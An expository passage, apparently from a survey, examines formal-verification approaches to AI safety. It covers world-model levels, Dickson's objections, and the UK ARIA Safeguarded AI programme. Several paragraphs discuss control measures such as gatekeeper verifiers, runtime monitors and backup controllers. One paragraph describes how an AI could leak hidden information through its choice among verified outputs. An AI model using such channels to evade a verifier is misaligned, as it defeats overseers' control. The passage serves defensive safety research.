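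Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish six levels of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column adds comparable cases from earlier sections.

| Level | World model | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | a network that engineers only test |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | the learned generators of camera images |
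| 2 | machine-learned causal models with probabilities, which people test against their own models | none |
| 3 | causal models with probabilities that human experts have fully audited | the hand-written equations for cruise control |
| 4 | models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | none |
| 5 | none; the specification has to hold in every possible world | the most general environment |

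Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written engineering models at level 4 or 5. This is higher than their own definitions support, because the cruise-control benchmark comes with no proof that its equations follow from physics. Level 5 suits properties of a program's own outputs, but a property about outcomes, such as whether an action injures someone, needs a world model.

One system can mix levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check them all. This works for a driver, because tyres and engines limit what the car can do, but much less well for someone reading messages from a persuasive AI system. The set would have to include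 everything the messages might lead that person to do, so the verifier would reject almost every message.

The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and the verifier has proved the specification for n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the real system meets it with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε of one in a million and ten steps a second, this gives 96.5% for an hour but only 42% for a day. Reaching 99% for a day would require ε to be about 1 in 86 million. The engineer also can't just rely on an ε measured before deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, in which the model may be wrong more often.

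Two replies have been given to the worry that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that an AI system that could carry out elaborate dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. The second argument is weaker, because a safety proof has to cover every path the world might take, while a plan needs good predictions along only one. An AI system's own predictions may also be in a form that nobody can inspect.

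### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, expects no strong guarantees of this kind against major AI threats in the near term. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. About half of all missions have failed, so removing every software fault would lower the failure rate only to about 40%, assuming the causes add up.

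Dickson's most basic objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical model, not to the physical machine. Supporters of the proposal concede this but reply that an inexact model can still support a guarantee, provided it over-approximates the real system's behavior. A runtime monitor can then compare observations with the model and switch to a backup controller when they disagree. Critics object that a real guarantee would make the monitor unnecessary. The guarantee and the monitor are compatible if the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition.

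The supporters mention a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its developers approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot plays well, which shows that a simple model can be good enough for training. But the supporters acknowledge that the approximation has no certified error bound, which a proof would require.

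Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. Dalrymple and colleagues consider current physics accurate enough for many purposes, as long as the specification keeps the system within the conditions where the theories hold. But they admit that deriving a usable model from physical laws would take an immense amount of computation. Supporters limit the proposal to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. They concede that it doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, so Dickson's objection still holds in those cases.

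The two sides disagree most about biology. Dickson writes that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. Supporters reply that a verifier could do a narrower check, comparing each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells and approving the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. This check over-approximates the danger, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

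The narrower check avoids simulating a body, but it doesn't cover every kind of harm. Dickson also mentions DNA inserted directly into a human cell with a gene-editing tool, without needing a virus. Supporters concede that their wider plan for biological defence is beyond current capabilities. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds considers such proposals wildly beyond the state of the art, partly because the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

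**Unmeasurable starting conditions.** Even a simulation with complete rules needs a specified starting state. Dickson points out that a map of about a millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes. A model with ranges doesn't need exact values, which answers the objection for many engineered systems. The cruise-control proof, for instance, covers a range of starting gaps. In a chaotic system, however, small differences grow quickly, so a narrow starting range soon spreads over almost every possible state. Supporters accept that the proposal does not suit systems dominated by chaotic behaviour.

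Dickson expects guarantees to hold at best for rough approximations over short periods. Supporters reply that a short period can be enough. An AI system could run for a fixed time and then shut down unless the verifier approves it again. Another design pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup and checks only that the backup could still take over after the next two steps. This works only if the backup can recover from what the advanced controller has done, which is impossible if, for example, somebody has already read a message it sent.

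A buyer of a DNA synthesiser can check a proof on a computer, but can't easily check that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. Supporters propose cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) still listed checking this match as a problem needing further work.

Dickson accepts that AI will make proofs easier to find but sees little evidence that it will help as much with writing models. Supporters expect AI assistants to draft models and find gaps in them, while people audit the result. Ammann writes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit those especially carefully. As proof search gets faster, work on the admissible inputs therefore becomes a larger share of what remains.

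A more capable AI system could also misuse the freedom a specification leaves. If 1,000 schedules all pass the verifier, the AI's choice among them can carry about 10 bits of hidden information to another program. Supporters suggest requiring a proof that only one answer is correct, so the AI can only give that answer or withhold it. Few practical tasks have a single correct answer, but a looser rule could limit the number of acceptable answers.

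Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits of specifying safe behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. Young shows that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet tools can verify small ones, so Young's result does not rule out proofs for particular systems.

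### What Safeguarded AI has demonstrated

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The programme originally planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that lets through only outputs with a guarantee. ARIA wrote that its success would depend on showing that the gatekeeper works in such a setting. In April 2025, nine teams received funding to prepare applications, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

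ARIA has since changed the plan twice. It first cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, although projects already under way could continue. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

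These reasons do not include a failure of world models of physical systems. But the change removed the phase most likely to test those models and moved the programme towards problems where the environment is easier to describe. A proof about software can often allow every possible input, as at level 5, while a proof about a power grid needs a model of demand, weather and equipment.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes work in progress. It does not report a finished demonstration of a learned controller with a safety guarantee, though individual teams may have published their own results. One team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes, and is now developing applications with industrial partners. ARIA is also funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs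 for production-grade software and hardware. An ARIA essay, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, treats it as an open question how far such methods can go.

The main precedent is HACMS, an earlier US programme. Its verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. People wrote that software and its proofs by hand, so the result doesn't show that the same methods work for a trained network. Ammann writes that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She considers learned certificates promising because a small program can check them even when they are hard to find.

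The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a comparable project that starts from a trained network. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that does the same. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition has an exact definition and doesn't interact with an environment, so the proof needed no environment model. None of these projects reports a safety proof for a learned controller outside a narrow domain.
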